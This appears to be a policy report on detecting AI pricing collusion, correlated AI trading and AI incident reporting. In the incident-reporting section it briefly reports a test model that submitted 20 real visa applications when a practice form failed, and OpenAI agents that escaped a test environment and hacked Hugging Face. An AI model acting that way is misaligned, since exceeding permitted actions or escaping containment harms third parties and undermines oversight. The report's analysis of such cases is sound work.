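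Product differences can keep prices above cost even when sellers compete. In Calvano's market, competing sellers charge 47% more than cost because some customers prefer one product and will not switch over a small price difference. An authority that used cost as its competitive benchmark would wrongly flag these sellers. Costs and demand also change, often for every seller at once. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that strategic price changes are hard to distinguish from responses to demand or to a seller's remaining capacity.

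Prices can also stay high because the pricing software never learned to compete. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that this can happen with Q-learning. Suppose both sellers' tables of estimated values start at zero, and both sellers charge a high price in the first period and earn 10 each. With a learning rate of 0.15, each seller's entry for the high price rises to 1.5. The entry for undercutting stays at zero, even if undercutting would have earned 18, because neither seller has tried it. Both therefore keep charging the high price unless a random experiment reveals the better option. The probability of getting stuck has a proven lower limit above zero, which rises when sellers experiment less, learn faster or earn more at the high price.

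Pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without any threat of punishment for undercutting. John Asker and colleagues showed this with Q-learning sellers that had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival for cutting its price. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports their explanation that each seller updates only its value estimate for the price it charged. When sellers also calculated what other prices would have earned and updated those estimates too, they priced competitively.

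Bichler and colleagues found high prices with another simple algorithm, UCB, which tracks how much each of its own prices has earned and favors those it has tried less often. It doesn't use rivals' prices. Two UCB sellers ended up at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the maximum allowed price). Most of the other standard algorithms in the study moved close to the competitive price.

Brown and MacKay found that prices can also rise when some sellers' technology updates prices more often than their rivals' does. A slower seller has little to gain from a price cut if it expects a faster rival to respond before many customers have switched. The faster seller may be responding to the market in its own interest, with no plan to punish anyone.

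Apparent punishment can be misleading too. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the test of forcing one Q-learning seller to cut its price, and the rival again cut its own. But the rival also cut its price when the researchers forced the first seller to *raise* its price, even though the rival could have gained customers by keeping its price unchanged. Both sellers may simply have learned to return to their usual price after any disturbance. A seller's response to price cuts is therefore weaker evidence of punishment unless its response to price increases has also been tested.

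Ye's patient sellers punished small price cuts with several periods of very low prices. The cuts were unprofitable 83% of the time when demand was low and 69% of the time when it was high. For the less patient sellers, price cuts were profitable in about 55% of cases, so punishment cannot fully explain why their prices stayed up.

### What German fuel prices could show

The German researchers had to infer adoption from breaks in stations' pricing habits. The later version of the study used the number of daily price changes, how quickly stations responded to competitors, and how they reacted to crude oil prices and local weather.

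Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, which can distort a comparison. If stations with growing margins are more likely to buy it, their margins will be higher even if the software has no effect. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of stations in its brand that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters might subsidize software across its network for reasons unrelated to one station's local market. The method could still mislead if brands that promoted the software changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time.

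Using this approach, Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. They note that the larger increase is similar to estimates of the effect of coordination on fuel margins elsewhere.

The comparison with local monopolies is still the best evidence that the software weakened competition, and the published abstract by Clark, Ershov and their co-authors reports the same result as the draft. The faster reactions are weaker evidence, because adopters were identified partly by their speed of response, so some change in speed was built into the definition. But that does not explain why only price cuts drew a faster response.

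### What US rents could show

The main study of US apartments, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), had better information about who used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim collected adoption dates from industry surveys, press releases and the social media profiles of management companies, and matched them to rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in the 50 largest metropolitan areas. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software, mostly one of two products, YieldStar and LRO. RealPage, which owned YieldStar, bought LRO in 2017.

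The software could raise rents by helping landlords track demand or by coordinating them. A recession helps separate these explanations, because landlords who track demand well should cut rents sooner than others and keep more apartments occupied, whereas coordination should not lower rents. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than similar buildings without it. The software therefore helped landlords track demand, at least to some extent.

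During the recovery, the same buildings had higher rents and lower occupancy. Coordination could explain this, but so could a landlord noticing rising demand early. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighborhoods. If the software only tracks demand, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. But where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The share of buildings using the other product made no significant difference.

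These results suggest coordination among customers of the same vendor, but higher costs in those neighborhoods could produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore estimated tenants' demand in ten cities and used it to compare two models of landlord behavior, one in which each landlord maximizes its own profit and one in which all users of the same software maximize their joint profit.

Each model implies a different markup, and subtracting it from the rent gives an implied cost. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,431, the average in Calder-Wang and Kim's sample. If the markup without coordination is $440, the cost must be $991. If coordination adds $25, the cost must be $966. The rent is consistent with both models, but some things, such as the features of competing buildings nearby, affect demand and markups without affecting costs. If the implied costs change with those features, something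 is wrong with the model that produced them.

The test favored joint profit maximization among users of the same software before the 2017 merger. It found no significant evidence of coordination between users of YieldStar and LRO, and the result for the merged company was also inconclusive. The researchers stress that they tested whether markups were consistent with coordination and did not observe coordination directly.

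Estimates of the harm vary widely. The paper, dated February 18, 2026, gives an average markup increase of $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments. That works out at $1.26 billion a year, although the paper's figure is about $1.5 billion. Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented six days later give $53 a month. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing*. Even $70 is only about 5% of the average rent in the ten-city sample, so an ordinary screen for high rents could easily miss it.

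Other researchers question whether the higher rents and empty apartments show coordination. An article from PYMNTS describes a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol in which a landlord may leave an apartment empty in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more later, so lower occupancy does not require coordination. The model also predicts that coordination will bring only small gains when buildings are nearly full, because a competitor has few apartments to offer tenants put off by a rent increase. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that landlords who pool their data set different rents because they are better informed, even if each is still competing.

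In its 2024 case against RealPage, the US Justice Department alleged that landlords had coordinated through software that pooled their confidential data. Because it had evidence about how the software worked, the department could make a legal argument that high rents alone could not have supported. The settlement proposed in November 2025 would require RealPage to stop using competitors' nonpublic information when its software generates prices.

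### What cost and demand data can separate

Cost data would help an authority check whether prices rose only because products became more expensive to supply. Fuel margins already account for the wholesale price, but not for wages or rent at each station. For apartments, the relevant cost is harder to measure because it includes the value of keeping a unit free for a later tenant, which accounting records may not show.

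Data on quantities, such as liters sold or apartments occupied, would let an authority estimate demand and calculate what competing sellers would charge. The data are most useful if they cover a downturn, when software that tracks demand should lower prices. In a boom, tracking demand and coordinating can both raise prices and reduce occupancy. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how customers choose between products, and a small error could hide or exaggerate a markup of $25 on a rent of $1,431.

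The software census that Clark and Ershov recommend would let researchers check whether fuel margins rose more where neighboring stations shared a vendor, a comparison that the rental study could make. Sellers that use the same model may also make similar mistakes, which is a separate problem for anomaly detection.

Even perfect data on costs, demand and software would not show why sellers charge high prices. Two sellers might charge the monopoly price because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut, or because their software never tried a lower price. If costs and demand are the same, prices, sales and profits are the same in both cases. A test like the one used for rents would probably favor joint profit maximization in both, since it compares markups and not the reasons for them.

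The difference would show only when a price changed unexpectedly. A new competitor, a software failure or a manager who overrides the system might cause such a change, and an authority with detailed price records could study what happened next. Without such a change, the authority would have to run test prices through the software.

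## Anomaly detection when many firms use similar AI systems

Pricing and trading algorithms can harm buyers without leaving any of the markers that investigators know from human cartels. A regulator might therefore prefer anomaly detection, which is a systematic way to look for anything unusual.

### Four steps and a worked example

Suppose a supervisor wants to catch insider traders, who buy a company's shares because they know about an announcement that will raise the price. The supervisor first models normal behavior. Over the past 60 trading days, daily volume might have averaged 1.0 million shares, with a standard deviation of 0.2 million. The supervisor then measures the departure from normal. If 1.9 million shares trade today, the departure is (1.9 − 1.0) / 0.2, or 4.5 standard deviations.

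The third step is to set a threshold. At three standard deviations, the detector would flag today's trading. If volumes followed a bell curve, innocent trading would cross that threshold on 0.135% of days, so a supervisor watching 5,000 stocks would get about seven false positives a day. Extreme volumes are more common than a bell curve predicts, so the true number would probably be higher.

The fourth step is to update the baseline, usually by dropping the oldest day and adding the newest. Without updates, a company that grew steadily would eventually trigger a flag every day.

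Unlike the Swiss bid screens, an anomaly detector can learn without labeled cases. But it also flags takeover rumors, strikes and data entry errors, and its accuracy is hard to measure because there are no labels to check it against.

### When the baseline already contains the harm

An anomaly detector built on Nasdaq quotes in the early 1990s would have missed the dealers who avoided odd eighths and flagged any dealer who used one to offer a better price, because odd eighths were so rare. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites the Nasdaq research as evidence that supracompetitive pricing is quite common in financial markets. If so, many baselines built from market history already include some harm.

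Updating can also introduce harm into a baseline that had none at first. Suppose a fuel station's margin rises by 0.2 cents per liter every month as its software learns, and the authority flags any margin more than 2 cents above the average of the previous 12 months. That average lags a steady rise by six and a half months, so the gap never exceeds 6.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 cents. In 16 months, the station could add 3.2 cents to its margin without triggering a flag, which matches the increase estimated for two-station markets in the German researchers' draft.

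A fixed baseline would flag the same station after about ten months. But fixed baselines go out of date, and this one would also have flagged stations across Germany when the noon rule raised margins in 2026.

Even harmless AI adoption can make a baseline obsolete. German fuel stations changed their pricing habits when they adopted pricing software, so a detector built on data from before 2017 might have flagged many of them just for using it. The authority could stop these flags by rebuilding the baseline from newer data, but any effect of the software on margins would then count as normal.

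It could instead compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not, as researchers did for German fuel and US apartments. This becomes harder as more firms adopt AI, or if the remaining firms start to follow the software's prices.

Comparing AI users with each other has a different weakness. If a vendor updates a model that most firms in a market use, those firms may all change their behavior on the same day, so none of them will stand out from the rest.

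### What financial supervisors can see

Financial supervisors have better data for anomaly detection than most other regulators. Exchanges log every order and trade with a precise time, and surveillance software compares them with usual patterns. The software might alert an analyst when volume jumps before a takeover or when a trader cancels far more orders than usual. The analyst looks for an ordinary explanation, such as news about the company, and if there is none, asks brokers to identify who placed the orders.

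Supervisors can also combine records from many firms. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that no single firm's records can show whether AI agents are colluding, following each other or failing together.

Even with such data, finding a cause can be slow. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. This "flash crash" was obvious without an alert. To explain it, the SEC analyzed data on more than 19 billion traded shares, along with the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

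Twelve days after the crash, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The report noted that trading data collection was neither standardized nor fully automated. By then, the agencies had narrowed their search to an hour of trading in a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. About 250 firms traded the contract in that hour, and one of them sold and never bought between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m., as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported.

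The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings September 30, almost five months after the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. One institution then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, and traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the shock. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

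A similar investigation should now start faster because in 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail that follows each order in US-listed stocks and options from start to finish. But an order record does not normally show which AI model chose the trade or why.

### AI traders that learn to hold back

Traders can collude by trading too little. Suppose a share costs $100, four traders know that it will be worth $101 tomorrow, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys 20 shares, which pushes the price to $100.80, and together they earn 80 × $0.20 = $16. If they jointly buy only 50 shares, the price reaches $100.50 and they earn 50 × $0.50 = $25, but the price stays further from the share's true value.

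*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether algorithms would learn to do this. It simulated a more realistic market in which a market maker sets the price, some investors trade at random, and the informed traders are Q-learning algorithms that cannot communicate. The algorithms learned to hold back across a wide range of conditions, in two different ways.

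When there was little random trading, the last price was a good indication of whether everyone had held back. The algorithms traded cautiously after a small price movement and aggressively after a large one, so a trader who stopped holding back would face tougher competition in the next period. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

With more random trading, prices became too noisy for that strategy, but the algorithms often traded cautiously anyway. If an algorithm made a large trade just as random traders moved the price against it, it lost a lot of money, sharply lowered its estimate of how profitable aggressive trading was, and rarely tried it again. Good luck had no such lasting effect, because an algorithm that overestimated aggressive trading kept doing it, and later results corrected the estimate. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", and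 it resembles the behavior of the Q-learning sellers that kept prices high because they had never tried a lower one.

Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and markets less liquid, meaning it became harder to trade without moving the price. More noise, or random trading, weakened the first kind but strengthened the second, so a supervisor cannot assume that a noisy market is safe.

With the first kind, an anomaly detector could easily flag the competitive periods as the problem, because the algorithms held back most of the time and only occasionally traded aggressively. The second kind has no punishment periods to detect. To see directly that traders were holding back, a supervisor would have to know what they knew about the asset's value, which is easy in a simulation but very hard in a real market.

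Some critics object to calling this collusion. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the researchers say was absent. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind may not qualify under the definition used in earlier work on pricing algorithms. Other investors lose whether or not it is called collusion, although the label may matter legally.

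It is also unclear how far the results apply to more advanced systems. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites research in which pricing agents based on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of a table, settled closer to competitive prices. But reinforcement learning is already used in real markets. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it.

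### What supervisors fear

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act in ways that make such periods more likely. In November 2026, committee member Jonathan Hall said that AI trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The committee's own assessment that month considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

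Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, expressed concern about traders using a few AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The European Central Bank found that financial firms could face shared risks from the same AI technology even when they used it for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

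These warnings are about what could happen. Few studies have observed AI agents trading together in a live market, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* says most of the evidence on their collusion and herding comes from simulations.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can produce sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent and so tend to cancel out. Traders who run the same model may make the same errors, which would not cancel out.

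### How similar are two copies of one model?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this in simulated auctions. They gave 20 language models from 19 developers three different prompts each, producing 60 agents that all bid on the same 200 orders. They then removed the part of each bid that could be explained by features of the order, such as its size and urgency, and checked whether the remainders moved together.

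The average correlation was +0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two agents running the same model under different prompts, compared with +0.0001 between agents running different models. The effect did not hold for every developer, with averages ranging from −0.05 to +0.17. It also disappeared when the researchers raised the models' temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes their output more random.

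A correlation of 0.053 is very small, but it could matter if many traders share a model. Suppose 100 traders estimate a share's value, and each one's error has a standard deviation of $1. The error in their average estimate has a standard deviation of 10 cents if the errors are independent, but 25 cents if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.053.

Correlations between models can be much higher in other tasks. Xu and colleagues cite a study that found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three independently developed models. They suggest this is because good forecasters all approach the same truth, whereas a bid has no single right answer. Trading involves a lot of forecasting, so the auction results may understate how similarly AI traders would behave.

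### Why more data did not help in Ethereum auctions

Tests that use only one seller's prices can miss coordination between sellers, so it makes sense to compare firms. If unrelated bidders were independent, detecting coordination this way would mostly require collecting enough data. About 2,800 auctions would then give an auditor an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.053 from zero.

Xu and colleagues used auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, to check how independent real bidders are. Firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid to have their blocks added to the blockchain. The bids are public, and each builder has a lasting identity. They collected 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days, removed the variation that public information could explain, and correlated what remained for each pair of builders.

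To flag no more than 5% of ordinary pairs, a screen must set its threshold at the 95th percentile of their correlations, which was about +0.91 across all pairs. Some operators lawfully bid under several identities, and excluding pairs that the researchers could trace to one operator lowered the threshold to +0.81. Excluding pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered it to +0.50. Even the +0.50 threshold is more than nine times the correlation between two copies of a language model in the simulated auctions.

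More data did not solve the problem. Observing more auctions makes it less likely that two independent bidders will look similar by chance, but it does not reduce the real similarity between bidders.

The researchers showed this with 55 pairs of builders that had at least 3,000 auctions in common. They compared the correlation between each pair's bids with the correlation expected by chance if the bids were unrelated.

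| Auctions used per pair | 95th percentile from chance alone | 95th percentile observed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 0.910 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.898 |
| 3,000 | 0.028 | 0.893 |

An attempt to remove influences common to all the builders lowered the observed correlations only slightly and increased the correlation that chance alone could produce.

The baseline problem applies here too, because the researchers could not confirm that every remaining pair was competing honestly. If some were colluding, their correlations raised the threshold and made collusion harder to detect.

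The study has other limits. Block builders do not run language models, so the two sets of results come from very different bidders. The language models were mostly small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently. The lower threshold of +0.50 rests on the assumption that builders who bid at the same moment share infrastructure. If some of them are competitors, the researchers excluded honest pairs and the true threshold is higher.

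### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators should count how many independent decision-makers a market has. Their proposal uses the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration equal to the sum of squared market shares. Ten bidders with 10% each give an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one operator turns out to control five of them, the index rises to 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30.

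The researchers calculated the index for one day of Ethereum auctions, using each bidder's share of the leading bids. Treating all 40 bidding identities as separate gave 0.0655, equivalent to about 15 equal bidders. Grouping them into 23 operators gave 0.2277, equivalent to between four and five equal bidders. Including operators that could be identified only by how similarly their identities bid raised the index to 0.2782.

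High correlation is therefore more useful for finding common ownership than for proving collusion. A threshold of 0.80 picked out 96% of the pairs known to have the same operator and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. But the known pairs came from only six operators, and ownership labels were available for half of the builders on that day. Grouping builders by bids alone also made mistakes, such as merging two operators labeled as separate.

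Counting decision-makers works like a structural screen. It can show that a market has fewer competitors than it appears to, but not that they are doing anything wrong. It may also miss shared AI, because two independent companies that rent the same model count as two operators. A correlation as low as 0.053 would not reveal the connection, so the regulator would have to ask which model they use.

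### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious technical failures. So many failures in one week made people suspect a common cause, and AI was an obvious candidate.

Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about apps and websites, is a rough anomaly detector for outages. Gioino reported in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026) that it logged 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to November 17, four times the typical weekly number. On the last day, it flagged 67 US services, compared with 16 on a typical day.

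Other ways of counting make the week look less strange. Microsoft alone accounted for nearly 3.9 million reports, and without them the total would have been only about 1.6 times the usual level. Downdetector calls an outage large if one company receives more than 50,000 US reports in a day. Large outages average about 1.2 a week, and four happened that week. If they occurred independently at that rate, four or more would fall in the same week once or twice a year by chance. The count for the previous 30 days was normal, because October had been quiet.

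Downdetector's data cannot show what caused an outage, so the explanations came from the organizations themselves. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI was not responsible. The FAA's initial investigation pointed to two sites, and a contractor had been installing a new router at one of them. Chase reported a software bug, and Apple reported a faulty internal update. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link.

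AI did play an indirect part in at least one failure. It had helped uncover security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to restart after this patching, including the NSA's. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch for the outages more generally. But Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed nine incidents from that week and found explicit reports of security patching only for the NSA's.

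## Counting incidents and estimating rates of harm

Unlike prices and trades, harms such as crashes, scams and dangerous advice are usually recorded only when someone reports them. To estimate how common they are, a regulator has to account for both missing reports and exposure.

### How an event becomes a statistic

Before an incident can be counted, somebody has to notice the harm. Anyone in a car crash will notice, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a scoring system may never find out. Sometimes the developer is best placed to notice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications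 in May and August 2026, and Anthropic disclosed them in October.

Somebody also has to connect the harm to an AI system. In May 2023, a patient had a stroke during sinus surgery, allegedly in part because of TruDi, a surgical navigation system that uses AI. Strokes have many causes, so a hospital could easily record this one without mentioning the software. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, added the case about three years later, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

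The person who makes the connection then has to report it, which takes time and requires knowing where to send the report. Companies may have reasons not to report incidents. Finally, whoever runs the database has to decide whether the report qualifies, classify it and merge it with any other reports of the same event.

Harms can go unrecorded at several stages, and these losses multiply. Suppose an AI system harms 1,000 people. If 40% of them notice the harm, 50% of those suspect the AI, 20% of those report it and the database accepts 80% of the reports, the database will contain 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 incidents. If news coverage then doubles the reporting rate, the count will rise to 64, even though the system is no more harmful.

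### What press-based databases count

The AI Incident Database had assigned 1,618 incident numbers by the end of July 2026, including 148 in the previous three months, or fewer than two a day. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger. It grew from 18,935 entries around November 10 to about 19,533 in early December, or almost 30 a day.

The OECD's monitor grows faster partly because it is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its entries for December 1, 2026 include two events that had not harmed anyone: a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and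 SpaceX to put a data center into orbit.

Automatic grouping can also go wrong. One entry from that day combines cyberattacks on the Canadian government with an unrelated test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK. A separate entry appears to cover the same Canadian attack, so the monitor probably counted it twice.

Human editors introduce a different bias, because the entries depend on where they look. At least 15 of the AI Incident Database's 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. The database had added 109 entries in the previous three months, many from Atherton's searches of news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm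 occurs, and the same caution applies to the increase from 109 entries to 148.

Longer trends are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. More harm could explain this, but so could more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

The OECD tries to adjust for press interest by dividing the number of incidents by the total number of AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of this data, found that incidents were rising but their share of AI news was stable. This correction is useful, but the denominator measures how much journalists write about AI, not how much people use it. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' finances, the share would fall even if AI harmed as many people as before.

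Press-based databases are also much better at recording some harms than others. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of the 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database, while economic harms, including pricing, account for only five. One of the five is an allegation that Kalibrate's fuel-pricing software helped California gas stations coordinate higher prices. A scam victim knows that money is missing, but a German driver who pays three cents a liter too much has no reason to complain about software. Price data are far more useful than incident reports for that kind of harm.

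A well-documented incident can show that a type of harm is possible and how it came about, but the number of entries in an incident database is weak evidence of how common that harm is.

### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting should make regulators less dependent on the press. The table compares three laws.

| Law | Who must report | Standard deadline | Shorter deadlines | Recipient |
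|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour reports |
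| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; law enforcement or a public safety agency for the 24-hour reports |

The EU deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and California's run from when the company discovers it. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one did, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

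The start date of the EU duty is less clear. In September 2025, the European Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 did not postpone the article on incident reporting, but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, treats these as the start dates for incident reporting too in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. This seems the practical reading, since a provider cannot have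 duties for a high-risk system before the law defines one.

Even then, many harms will fall outside the EU rules. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for fuel or apartments. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. It puts 35% in the high-risk category and 3% in the prohibited category. If those labels are roughly right, about 60% of recorded incidents involve systems in neither category.

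The two state laws cover fewer systems and require more serious harm. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In New York, critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

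Reporting thresholds can exclude incidents like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Reports of near misses would also provide more data, because near misses are usually more common than disasters.

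However, developers cannot report everything. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where its developer may be unable to see what happens. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue for independent reporting on open models and AI agents. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defense official in charge of designing the reporting process.

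None of the three laws has yet produced public totals. SB 53 (text from Counsel Stack) requires California to publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028. Individual reports in California are exempt from public records requests. Johnson (2025) points out that the public will not learn which models were involved.

California's totals will not give a rate of harm either, because incident reports do not have to include how much people were using the model. They must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

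### Comparing products when exposure is unknown

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of side effects but often do not know how many people took the drug. Disproportionality analysis works around this by comparing the mix of reports about one product with the mix about all others:

reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the product that mention a particular harm, b is the number that do not, and c and d are the same counts for all other products. A common rule flags a product if the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports mention the harm, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

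Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about an AI system for surgical navigation, and 30 of them mention nerve injury. Of 10,000 reports about other navigation systems, 100 mention nerve injury. The ratio is (30 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000), or 3, so the rule would probably flag the AI system.

The next table shows how the ratio would change if people reported differently but the system caused the same number of nerve injuries. Reports about other systems do not change.

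| What changes | Reports of nerve injury | Other reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 970 | 3.0 |
| All reporting about the system halves | 15 | 485 | 3.0 |
| A news story prompts 60 more reports of nerve injury | 90 | 970 | 8.5 |
| Surgeons report only a third as many nerve injuries | 10 | 970 | 1.0 |
| A display fault prompts 2,000 unrelated complaints | 30 | 2,970 | 1.0 |

The ratio stays the same if people underreport every problem equally, which is the method's main advantage over a simple count. But publicity about one harm can cause a false positive, and selective underreporting or many trivial complaints can cause a false negative.

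A product can also have a high ratio without being riskier. If the AI system caused nerve injuries as often as its rivals but received only a third as many other complaints, its ratio would be about 2.9. The method is therefore best used to decide which reports to read first.

*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports about medical devices that use AI, all received by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2015 and October 2021. About 82% involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, and only 16% described actual harm to a patient. Mistakes in using the devices made up 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely as device faults to involve harm, so a regulator that looked only for faulty algorithms would miss important causes of injury. These figures can't be used to calculate how often the devices harm patients,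 because nobody reports the uses that go well.

### Why driverless cars are the best case

Driverless cars avoid many of these problems. Crashes are hard to overlook, it is usually obvious which car was involved, and US companies must report them under a federal order. The companies also know how far their cars have driven.

A large fleet can have more crashes than a small one even if it is safer per mile, so estimating risk requires data on exposure as well as crash counts. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounted for most US crash reports about driver-assistance systems, but attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

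A rate of incidents per mile is also accurate only if the incidents happened during the miles counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles. Human drivers in the US have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so driverless cars look somewhat safer, but the paper advises caution about the comparison. Counting incidents from several places but miles only from California raises the driverless rate, as does including near misses that no human driver would report to the police. The database also misses crashes that the press did not cover, which lowers the rate.

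The robotaxi company Waymo publishes better-matched figures. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, or about 78 instead of 435.

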